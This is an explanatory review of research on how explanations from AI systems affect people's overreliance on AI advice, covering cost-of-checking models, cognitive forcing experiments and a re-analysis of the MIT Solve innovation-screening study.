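Two features of the design weaken the evidence. The people who saw written directions joined after the highlighted-path group had finished, so people were not randomly assigned between the two. The researchers also chose mazes after two studies with a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The effects in those studies looked small, so the researchers stopped early and did not report the results. They suspect that even the longer passages were easy, because many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words.

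### A rule for when to check

The researchers' account comes down to a simple rule, which is that a person checks when the expected gain is larger than the effort. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check catches the error, $v$ the value of catching it and $c$ the cost of the effort in the same currency. The person checks if

$$p \times d \times v > c.$$

Suppose the AI is wrong 20 per cent of the time, a check catches 90 per cent of errors and each caught error is worth 10 pence. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 pence. If checking takes effort worth 3 pence, the person accepts the answer without checking. An explanation that cuts that effort to 1 pence makes the check worthwhile.

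Over 100 cases, a person who never checks accepts all 20 errors. Checking with the explanation catches 18 of them, which is worth 180 pence for 100 pence of effort. Without the explanation, the same checks would have cost 300 pence, so accepting every answer was the better choice even though it left ten times as many errors.

The rule also implies that explanations matter less as AI systems improve. Even a check that costs 1 penny is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 11 per cent of the time. People would not check an AI that is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, however clear its explanations, unless the stakes were higher.

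People don't know the true error rate, so they rely on their own estimate of $p$, which an explanation can also change. If a convincing reason lowers that estimate from 20 to 5 per cent, a check seems worth only 0.45 pence, so the person accepts the answer even though the explanation has cut the effort of checking to the equivalent of 1 pence. Trust and closure could both work this way. Researchers can therefore make the rule fit almost any result afterwards, unless they fix or measure the person's estimate in advance. Vasconcelos and colleagues did at least predict the direction of most of their effects before collecting the data.

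### A model of limited attention

The rule treats a check as all or nothing, but people can vary how much they think. *Beyond the Black Box*, a *Management Science* article by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, models a person who chooses how much attention to pay when deciding between two answers. A right decision is worth 1, and the model subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit of uncertainty that thinking removes.

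In the model, the AI is either good, and always right, or poor, and no better than a coin toss. The person doesn't know which, but a convincing explanation suggests a good AI and an unconvincing one suggests a poor AI. The level of explainability, $\xi$, is the chance that this clue is correct. It runs from 0.5, where the explanation is uninformative, to 1, where the clue is always correct.

The person thinks about a case only while their belief that the AI's answer is right stays below a threshold,

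$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1 + e^{1/\lambda}}.$$

Above the threshold, the person accepts the answer without further thought. The threshold falls as the cost of thinking rises. At a cost of 0.5, the person stops thinking at 88 per cent certainty, and at a cost of 0.83, as when someone is in a hurry, at 77 per cent.

For example, suppose the two answers are equally likely at first and half of all AIs are good, so the AI is right 75 per cent of the time. Without an explanation, the person is 75 per cent sure of its answer. If explanations are 90 per cent reliable, a convincing one raises the person's confidence to 95 per cent and an unconvincing one lowers it to 55 per cent. The model's formulas then give these results for 100 cases.

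| | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Right answers rejected (of 75) | Correct decisions | Amount of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, no explanation | 9.9 | 2.0 | 88.1 | 0.20 |
| Unhurried, with explanation | 5.9 | 2.6 | 91.5 | 0.16 |
| Hurried, no explanation | 22.3 | 0.8 | 76.9 | 0.02 |
| Hurried, with explanation | 9.4 | 4.7 | 85.9 | 0.07 |

The explanation reduces overreliance for both the unhurried and the hurried person, and it makes people reject slightly more right answers. It saves the unhurried person some thinking, because a convincing explanation settles half the cases. The hurried person thinks more than three times as much, because they were close to accepting everything without explanations and now have a reason for doubt in half the cases.

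Boyacı and colleagues prove that the pattern holds whenever the person's judgment and the AI's answer each add information. Explanations with little information save effort but leave accuracy and reliance unchanged. In the example, explanations that were 60 per cent reliable would move the unhurried person's certainty to 80 or 70 per cent. Both are below the threshold, so this person would still think about every case and make as many mistakes as before. More informative explanations reduce overreliance, but they also lead people to reject more right answers. They can also increase effort when the task is complex and people are short of time and doubt the AI, which is when explanations are most needed.

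In this model, people stop thinking because an explanation convinces them, much as in the closure hypothesis, but they accept fewer wrong answers because they know exactly how reliable the explanations are. If every explanation sounded convincing, including those for wrong answers, and a person still believed that convincing ones were 90 per cent reliable, that person would be 95 per cent sure every time, never think and accept all 25 wrong answers. An unhurried person who sees no explanations accepts 9.9. Fluent prose from a language model could plausibly have this effect.

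A good explanation might even lead a rational user to look for less evidence. In another formal model, *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), a person with no desire for closure can pay for an extra piece of evidence before deciding. Hiding the AI's reasoning can make that evidence seem more valuable, so the person is more willing to pay for it and decides more accurately.

### Explanations that people can verify

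Making an answer easier to check helps only if the check can show whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations so often fail mainly because they don't allow such a check. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and whether it describes the AI's actual reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to confirm.

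Their other examples show that the same format of explanation can make one answer easy to check but not another. If the AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence of a trusted biography that says so, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the highlights are accurate, but the reader still has to read the whole review because it may end by calling the film terrible.

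Fok and Weld reviewed 29 published comparisons to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the comparisons, and the team did better in all five. Teams did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence had been enough without an explanation. The match is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public.

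They give two reasons why seeing the AI's reasoning seldom exposes its errors. An AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds credible, and it can be right for a bad reason. In the second case, a user who spots the flaw may reject a correct answer, and will still have to solve the problem from scratch. The answers to many tasks also can't be verified when the decision is due. The loan officer can confirm that an applicant has an old debt, but no explanation can show whether they will repay.

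Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of overreliance, under which following an AI is a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. They argue that a person who is right 60 per cent of the time should obviously follow an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. They prefer to ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew. By that standard, the user who declined to pay 3 pence for a check worth 1.8 pence behaved sensibly.

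Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested both the maze result and the argument about verification. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options, including surgeon and physician. All participants saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that answer. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about the profession when they had no AI.

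The highlights reduced agreement with the AI's wrong answers on easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed with wrong answers slightly more often than people without them. This change with difficulty was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). When the researchers grouped the biographies into three levels of difficulty and compared how much the AI had raised agreement with wrong answers at each level, they found no significant difference between people with and without highlights.

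This is the reverse of the maze result, where the explanation helped only on hard mazes. Zhang and colleagues point out that difficulty differs between the two studies. A large maze takes longer, but anyone who perseveres will find the one right exit. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession, and a person who can't tell which is right has nothing to compare the AI's reasons with. In terms of the rule, the highlights may have reduced the effort of checking, but on hard biographies a check had little chance of catching the error. If that chance falls from 90 to 20 per cent, the check in the example is worth 0.4 pence.

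Explanations that make verification easy may also be rare. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few methods whose explanations take much less work to verify than the task itself, and suggests building more.

### What the account explains and what it leaves out

Effort alone can explain several earlier results, even if people have no wish for closure. The arguments for LSAT answers took about as much work to assess as the questions themselves, so they gave people little help in catching mistakes. In the student experiment, many people seem to have skipped the prose explanations, which took much longer to read than the grades they described.

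More recent evidence also fits. In the X-ray experiment of 2026, a card that made checking easier led people to look back at the image more often when the AI was wrong. In an experiment discussed later, some doctors caught errors by reading an AI's reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that full explanations reduced overreliance in two experiments. In one, people corrected spelling and grammar, and many could judge a suggested correction for themselves.

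The house-price study is harder to explain. The number of bathrooms was on the same screen as the formula, so checking it took almost no effort, but people who saw the formula were worse at noticing the mistake. The rule can account for this only if they thought a mistake unlikely or didn't expect to find one there. A simpler explanation is that the formula overloaded them with information.

The effort of checking also doesn't explain why explanations sometimes increase overreliance. If effort were the only factor, people would ignore an explanation that doesn't make checking easier and behave as they would with the answer alone. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, they accepted more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones. Boyacı and colleagues' model predicts the opposite of both. Those explanations must have made people too sure of the AI, whether by increasing their trust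 or by giving them a sense of closure.

The account also assumes that people judge the value of a check reasonably well, and research since 2025 casts doubt on this. Chan found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. *Attribution and Persuasion* cites a 2025 study by Caplin and colleagues in which people gained little from AI help because they overestimated their own accuracy. People who overrate their own judgment will also misjudge when a check is worthwhile, although this error should make them defer to the AI too rarely.

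The mazes are also a weak test of closure, because the AI's wrong explanations were visibly broken. The closure hypothesis is that people stop looking when a reason is coherent, and a path through a wall isn't coherent. The explanation and the evidence against it were in the same place, so people could catch the error without looking any further. A stronger test would use wrong paths that look legal and record whether people opened the evidence against them, as in the loan file test proposed earlier. If people shown a convincing path opened that evidence less often than people shown only the AI's answer, the effort of checking could not explain the difference.

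## Partial and delayed explanations

Most wrong explanations are less obviously wrong than a path through a wall. For these, the closure hypothesis suggests the unusual remedy of delaying the explanation or leaving part of it out, which should keep a person searching if a complete explanation would end the search.

Delaying or trimming an explanation is a form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty diagnoses. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation, because doing so is tiring, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is.

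### Answering first, waiting or asking

Participants looked at a photo of a meal, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove 10 per cent of the time. The researchers simulated an AI that got this ingredient right in 75 per cent of cases. In the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the photo and suggested replacing something else. Participants could spot the missing ingredient by comparing the AI's list of ingredients with the photo.

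Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and its explanation at once. The explanation estimated how much each of four substitutes would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The second design also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

Three forcing designs gave the same explanation later. In the first, people chose for themselves, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the AI's output only if they clicked a button. A baseline design had no AI. Each of the 199 online participants tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong about three of the 12.

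| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong. For the whole task, which included choosing the best substitute, the effect was smaller and not significant. People followed the AI's wrong suggestion 30 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 26 per cent with the forcing designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

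Overall accuracy did not improve, and the figures in the table suggest this is because forcing also made people reject some good advice. Out of 100 meals, the AI would be wrong on about 25, and forcing would raise the number of these that people got right from 2 to about 7. Since the total barely changed, people must have got fewer of the other 75 right, about 50 instead of 54. These figures are rough because the published averages are rounded and adjusted.

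### Who benefited and who disliked it

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average they did not find the task harder, and small drops in trust and liking were not significant. The trade-off the researchers emphasise comes from correlations across individual ratings. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they liked and trusted least.

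Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median on need for cognition.

| AI wrong, choosing the ingredient to remove | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: followed the AI | 77% | 57% |
| High need for cognition: chose correctly | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: followed the AI | 50% | 37% |
| Low need for cognition: chose correctly | 9% | 26% |

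The researchers conclude that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from forcing. On the whole task, it raised this group's share of correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent when the AI was wrong, while the other group's rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not significant. But the two groups improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient. The researchers also analysed each group separately, and a gain that is significant in one group but not in the other is weak evidence that the gains differ.

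The split also shows that, with the ordinary designs, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's mistakes more often than people who don't, which neither closure nor laziness would predict. When people with a low need for cognition didn't follow the AI's mistakes, they mostly made different ones. Only the people who enjoy thinking clearly objected to being forced. They trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones (3.56 against 3.89) and liked them less (3.44 against 3.75), while the other group's ratings hardly changed.

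### When answering first made things worse

Every AI design in the meal experiment included a full explanation, so the experiment shows the effect of delaying an answer and its explanation together, but not whether the explanation stopped people from checking the answer.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison. It reused the student graduation task, with an AI as accurate as before. About half of the 298 participants who finished answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and the rest saw it immediately. Some participants in each half also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction, highlighted in the student's table.

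Answering first increased overreliance. In the researchers' model, it multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of accepting it to 61 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overreliance, whether people answered first or not. Under the closure hypothesis, explanations should have increased overreliance most among people who saw everything at once and had no view of their own. But the explanations were only three highlighted facts, and a fluent paragraph might have had a larger effect.

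Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had put time into a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. This is hard to reconcile with the same group's earlier analysis of people who answered first, in which those who had spent longer on their answer were less likely to give it up, or with Kruglanski's theory that people stick with an answer they already have.

The difference between the two tasks may matter more than any theory of openness. People can see in a photo of a meal that the AI overlooked the bread, but they can't tell from a table of grades whether a student will drop out. People who answered first were right 67 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, and everyone's final accuracy was 73 per cent, the same as the AI's. Thinking for longer gave them little basis for contesting a wrong prediction. Other studies of answering first, which Spillner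 and colleagues review, were more encouraging. In one, veterinary radiologists who judged a case before seeing the AI's assessment agreed with it less often.

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that trust alone explains overreliance. Explanations raised reported trust among people who had answered first (3.34 out of 5 with explanations, 3.20 without) and lowered it among those who had not (3.09 with, 3.25 without). But reported trust correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often people agreed with the AI.

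### Leaving part of the explanation out

Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In their first experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, which is like a road map marked with distances. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short passages. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

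Suppose an AI suggests A to C to D to F as the shortest route from A to F. A full explanation could show the length of each step, 4 + 3 + 7 = 14. A partial explanation could show only the 4 and the 3, so that the person has to find the last length on the map and finish the sum. While looking, they may notice a line from A to B of length 5 and one from B to F of length 6. That route is only 11 long, so the suggestion is wrong. The missing step makes the person look at the map, in line with the closure hypothesis. But with the full explanation, they know straight away that any route shorter than 14 would prove the AI wrong.

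De Jong and colleagues found that partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, and that full explanations reduced it more. This fits the account in which people check more when checking takes less effort, because a full explanation leaves less of the check to do. Closure predicts the opposite order, with full explanations doing the most harm. Both tasks suit the effort account unusually well, since a person can add up a route or recognise a misspelt word. The result gives little evidence about how people respond to a polished argument on a question they cannot settle.

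Difficulty also mattered. In a later summary of the work, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) reports that participants engaged with the forcing designs when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that highlighted biographies helped people only on the easy cases. A gap in an explanation helps people who can fill it, but those who can't may most need protection from the AI's mistakes.

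People with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations and did better as a result. Cau and Spano found no such advantage in their loan study, so this result does not hold for every task.

### An explanation without an answer

Another approach is to show the explanation but withhold the answer, so people still have to work it out. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tried this with a nutrition quiz in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* People chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, which the explanation stated, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat."

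Their measure was learning. If people had thought about the explanation, they should be able to use the same fact later without help. Each fact therefore came up three times: once before any help, once with help and once afterwards. The researchers scored the improvement as

$$c = \frac{\text{later} - \text{first}}{1 - \text{first}}$$

when people improved, where "first" and "later" are the shares of questions answered correctly. Someone who went from 50 to 70 per cent would score 0.4, having closed 40 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. If people got worse, the researchers divided the change by the first score instead.

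Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each compared one AI design with the same two designs without AI. In one design without AI, people learned only whether their answer was right, and in the other they also read the explanation after answering.

| Design | Improvement while help was available | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 |
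| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| AI's explanation without its answer | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI, told right or wrong | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| No AI, told right or wrong, then shown the explanation | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

All three AI designs helped people choose while the help was on screen. Only the explanation without an answer taught them significantly more than being told whether they were right, and a replication with 270 new people confirmed this. When the explanation came with an answer, people seem to have used the answer and ignored the explanation, even when they had first given their own answer.

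Gajos and Mamykina offer a possible reason for the poor learning in the second experiment. Answering first may reduce overreliance by making people consult what they already know, not by making them combine it with what the AI tells them. People who do this still stop considering other answers, but they settle on their own instead of the AI's. This could also explain why the forcing designs in the meal experiment seem to have led people to miss some right answers.

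The AI in the quiz was always right, although participants had been told it might not be. The experiments therefore can't show whether an explanation on its own reduces overreliance, or whether people would reason their way to a wrong choice from a false explanation. Arrows on the screen pointed at the explanation in the third experiment and at the recommended answer in the other two, so participants in the third may have paid more attention to the explanation. The gains were again uneven. With the explanation alone, people with a high need for cognition improved by 0.39 and people with a low one by 0.26.

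### Closure or compulsory effort

Forcing designs can work even when an explanation would not have made people feel the question was settled. *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, Buçinca's dissertation, attributes overreliance to ready-made answers and explanations that people can adopt with minimal effort. On this view, forcing designs help by removing the effortless option. A person who has to state an answer before seeing the AI's must think about the case.

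Answering first made effort compulsory, but waiting 30 seconds or clicking to see the answer did not. The researchers found no significant difference between answering first and either of the other designs, which is modest evidence that compulsory effort doesn't fully explain why the designs worked. Each design had only a fraction of the 199 participants, so the study could have missed a real difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also reduced overreliance on AI in hard mazes without forcing participants to do anything.

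The quiz results support a different version of the closure hypothesis, in which the answer ends the search and the explanation hardly matters. This is consistent with Kruglanski's theory, since people with a need for closure want any firm answer. But compulsory effort explains the results equally well, because people who had only the explanation had to use it to get any help.

A fairer test would let people accept the answer immediately but make the explanation less satisfying. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. People relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, and also when the answer came with sources. The result for inconsistencies is better evidence for closure than anything in the forcing experiments, because nobody had to work harder to continue. It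 isn't conclusive, because a contradiction would also give a careful reader with no wish for closure good reason to doubt the answer.

### Arguing against the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing changes when people see the AI's explanation, but *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that these designs still explain only the machine's decision and offer no useful information about the other options. For example, a loan officer who has waited 30 seconds for the reasons to refuse an applicant still hasn't seen the reasons to approve that applicant.

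*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes two ways to reduce overreliance. Some methods, such as cognitive forcing, encourage people to consider the evidence themselves. Others, such as ordinary explanations, try to improve people's understanding of the AI and its reliability.

Showing people reasons against the AI's answer should encourage them to keep considering the question more directly than a delay does. When Bansal and colleagues gave reasons for the AI's second choice, people agreed with the AI less in those cases but did not become significantly more accurate. Constant objections could also make people reject good advice, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing counter-explanations, meaning reasons why the AI may be wrong, only when a user's trust is high. The paper predicts that this will reduce overreliance without an equal rise in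 the rejection of right answers, and that it will work better than objecting every time. It cites earlier studies in which counter-explanations reduced overreliance compared with ordinary supporting ones. Xu and colleagues go further by proposing AI agents that openly disagree, but their proposal has not yet been tested with users.

An AI can also respond to the user's reasons instead of supplying its own. In *AI help me think but for myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an investment task to compared a system that made recommendations with one that built on the reasons people had already written down. They found that the second system fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, while the recommending system took less effort and gave people more new ideas. Someone whose reasoning is mistaken from the start may need those new ideas more than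 help with the reasoning.

Adding material to an AI's advice does not always change how people rely on it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested added support features in high-stakes decisions. Written and visual explanations each improved reliance slightly but not significantly, and a feature based on human feedback left it about the same.

### What the extra thinking costs

A 30-second wait on each file would add 20 minutes to the morning of the loan officer with forty files. Answering first took less time in the student experiment, where it lengthened the average session from 13.8 to 16.4 minutes, but it led to more overreliance. The extra time might be worthwhile if forcing helped people catch serious errors. In the meal experiment, people subject to forcing caught about five more errors per 100 meals but lost about four right answers, so forcing is worthwhile only if accepting a bad suggestion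 does more harm than rejecting a good one.

De Jong points out that employers often adopt AI to speed up work, and measure their staff on speed. A company that sells a more demanding system also has to compete with others that offer the same advice without delay. Experienced staff may find it tedious to wait for advice they could judge at once, while novices might learn from having to reason alone.

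Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking people for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low. This would save time but miss the errors that the AI makes confidently. De Jong warns that a system tailored to each professional would have to assess their competence, and so would take over some of their control of how they work and learn.

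People may also get used to being interrupted. De Jong compares forcing designs to software warnings, which users learn to dismiss automatically, and expects people who see the same prompt every day to learn to answer it without thinking. He adds that people who reflect only when a system asks them to may lose the habit of doing so unprompted. These are conjectures, because most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session. The meal experiment took participants about 15 minutes, which is too short to show how people would respond to a 30-second wait after encountering it many times.

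## The innovation-screening experiment: written reasons and overridden recommendations

In the nutrition quiz, people seem to have used the AI's answer and ignored the explanation beside it. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) tested what written reasons add to an answer. It gave everyone the same recommendations on real applications to an innovation competition, but showed the reasons to only some people. The team later concluded from the same experiment that written reasons stop people from checking. No other field experiment has led to such a direct claim for the closure hypothesis, so it matters how well the data support it.

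### A strict adviser

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs annual competitions for social enterprises. Its staff screen every application and reject roughly half before outside judges see the rest. Lane and colleagues randomly chose 48 of the 531 submissions to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, which asked for technology that would give more people good health care.

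Each submission had to meet five criteria. Three were matters of fact: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge question and depended on technology. The other two, which MIT Solve's staff regarded as matters of opinion, were whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside judge's time.

GPT-4 assessed the submissions against one criterion at a time, with one past success and one past failure as examples. For each criterion, it wrote about 200 words of reasons and estimated the probability that the submission qualified. The researchers treated anything below 75 per cent as a failure, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. They also told the model to pass only submissions that clearly qualified. As a result, GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48 submissions, 11 on factual grounds and 17 on grounds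 of opinion.

The 228 people who screened the submissions included 72 experts (MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students or recent graduates. Each person judged between 10 and 30 submissions under two of three conditions: no AI, the AI's recommendation on each criterion, or the recommendation with its reasons. Together they made 3,002 decisions. Even in the no-AI condition, people could open an AI-written summary of the submission.

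A clock counted down from two and a half minutes for each submission. Reading the reasons for all five criteria would have taken about four minutes, so few people could have read them all. Kruglanski's theory predicts that this kind of time pressure makes people want a firm answer.

### Where written reasons changed decisions

The table shows how often people's decisions matched the AI's recommendation. People in the first column never saw the recommendation, so their figures show how often their decisions matched it without the AI's influence.

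| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on grounds of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone had a large effect. Written reasons added to it only when the AI rejected a submission on grounds of opinion, raising agreement by another 12 percentage points (p = 0.006). People passed 68 per cent of submissions without AI, 62 per cent with the recommendation and 57 per cent when they also saw reasons.

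If the reasons only made the AI look competent, they should have raised agreement in every row. But people already followed at least four in five recommendations in the first two rows, so there may have been little room for an increase there. The pattern also fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A screener who doubts that a project has a prototype can look for one in the application, but can't settle from the application whether the project deserves a judge's time.

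Experts and students responded similarly to the opinion-based rejections. But when the AI recommended passing a submission and gave its reasons, agreement rose by about 16 points among students and only 3 points among experts, compared with people who had no AI.

The p-value for the 12-point difference may be too low. The published margins of error are about what 3,002 independent decisions would produce, but each person made at least ten of those decisions. The difference is still the best-supported result in the experiment. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, and the difference stayed the same size when they accounted for how lenient each person was in general.

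### Whether people chose better projects

Agreeing with a strict AI is only useful if the AI is right. MIT Solve's judges each separately scored six randomly chosen submissions on four qualities. The next table shows how many points higher the judges scored the submissions that screeners passed than those they rejected. A larger gap means that the screeners' choices were closer to the judges' opinions.

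| Quality rated by the judges | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Lane and colleagues concluded that people who saw only the recommendation outperformed both other groups. The figures support an advantage over people without AI. But the two AI groups differ by at most 0.07 points, which is within the margin of error, and people who saw reasons did slightly better on feasibility.

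The judges' ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. The judges assessed the projects on paper, and nobody knows which of the 48 would have improved anyone's health. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a new idea can be hard to measure even after someone has put it into practice. The judges also scored how good each submission was, whereas the screeners decided whether it met a minimum standard.

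### What the mouse clicks show

The researchers recorded mouse clicks to see how people reached their decisions. The recordings covered 1,959 decisions by everyone except the 20 staff members. In the 2024 paper, they reported that people who engaged more deeply, as measured by clicks, were more likely to override the AI's factual rejections, especially when they had seen its reasons. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny.

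Their own estimates point the other way. They modelled the probability of passing a submission as a straight line that depends on the logarithm of the number of clicks. For submissions that the AI rejected on factual grounds, the slope was −0.394 among people without AI, and it was 0.285 higher among people who saw reasons. Doubling the clicks raises their logarithm by about 0.69, so for people who saw reasons the estimated change in the probability of passing is

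$$(-0.394 + 0.285) \times 0.69 \approx -0.08.$$

Among people who saw reasons, those who clicked twice as often were therefore about 8 points less likely to override the AI. Lane and colleagues interpreted the 0.285 as if it were the whole slope. They also treated it as a change in log-odds, which this kind of model does not estimate. The following table shows the same calculation for every condition.

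| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +15 | +7 | +11 |
| Reject on factual grounds | +27 | +15 | +8 |
| Reject on grounds of opinion | +7 | +22 | +16 |

*Estimated change in the chance of rejecting a submission when the number of clicks doubles, in percentage points.*

More clicks were associated with more rejections in every condition, including the one without AI. This may be partly because anyone who rejected a submission also had to select the criterion it had failed. The published analysis uses the total number of clicks, which can't distinguish a person who reread the application from one who spent the time on the AI's advice. The software also recorded how long people spent on particular parts of the page, which would have been closer to a measure of checking.

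Lane and colleagues suggest an explanation for the pattern in the bottom row. People who saw only that the AI had rejected a submission on grounds of opinion may have explored the submission to find out what the AI had objected to, and often come to agree with it. Those who saw the reasons could defer to the AI without exploring. This explanation fits the closure hypothesis, but the figure for people who saw reasons lies between the other two and does not differ reliably from either.

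If reasons had replaced exploration, people who saw them should also have clicked less or finished sooner. The number of clicks differed only marginally between the conditions (p = 0.09), and decision times hardly differed. The times may be similar because everyone had the same two-and-a-half-minute countdown, so reading the AI's reasons left less time for the application. In that case the reasons did displace some checking, but because time was limited and not because people felt that the question was settled.

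### How the conclusion changed

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) shifts the team's emphasis to a paradox in which explanations meant to strengthen people's judgment make them rely on the AI more. It reports the same numbers of people, submissions and decisions as in 2024. People with AI were 19 per cent more likely to match its recommendations, which is probably the rise from 54 to about 73 per cent in the 2024 data. The paper adds an analysis of the AI's reasons. People agreed more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the five criteria, and the team concluded that people had used coherence as a shortcut.

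Wright (2026), in the September trade press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper. In that version, the researchers say written reasons suppress "productive overrides" (correct decisions to go against a wrong recommendation) by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". They also report that people who saw reasons wrongly rejected substantially more projects, although Wright gives no figure for the increase.

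| Version | Effect on the quality of decisions | Account of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People with the recommendation alone did best | More clicks went with more overrides of factual rejections, especially with reasons |
| 2025 | Both AI conditions beat people without AI, and reasons added nothing | People took a coherent explanation as a sign that the AI was right |
| 2026 | Only the recommendation alone improved decisions | Reasons suppressed productive overrides |

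The new version appears to use the same decisions as the 2024 one. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post about the 2026 version by the technology company Okoone, gives agreement rates of 54 per cent without AI and roughly 75 per cent with either kind of AI help, as in 2024. According to Okoone, the new version classifies each decision as right or wrong by comparing it with the verdicts of four experts. Wright and Okoone both describe all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, although more than two-thirds were students or recent graduates.

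The new classification makes it possible to count productive overrides, but the count alone can mislead. Suppose people make 100 decisions about submissions that the AI rejected on grounds of opinion, and that experts would have advanced half of these submissions. In 2024, people rejected 44 per cent of such submissions when they saw only the recommendation and 56 per cent when they also saw reasons. If the reasons had the same effect on decisions about good and bad projects, the results would be as follows.

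| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects wrongly rejected (of 50) | 22 | 28 |
| Good projects passed: productive overrides | 28 | 22 |
| Weak projects correctly rejected (of 50) | 22 | 28 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 50 | 50 |

Productive overrides fall by about a fifth, but people make as many correct decisions as before. The reasons lead them to reject six more good projects and six more weak ones. In the terms of the first worked example, only the criterion has moved. Okoone reports a similar pattern, with reasons leading people to pass fewer weak projects and reject more good ones.

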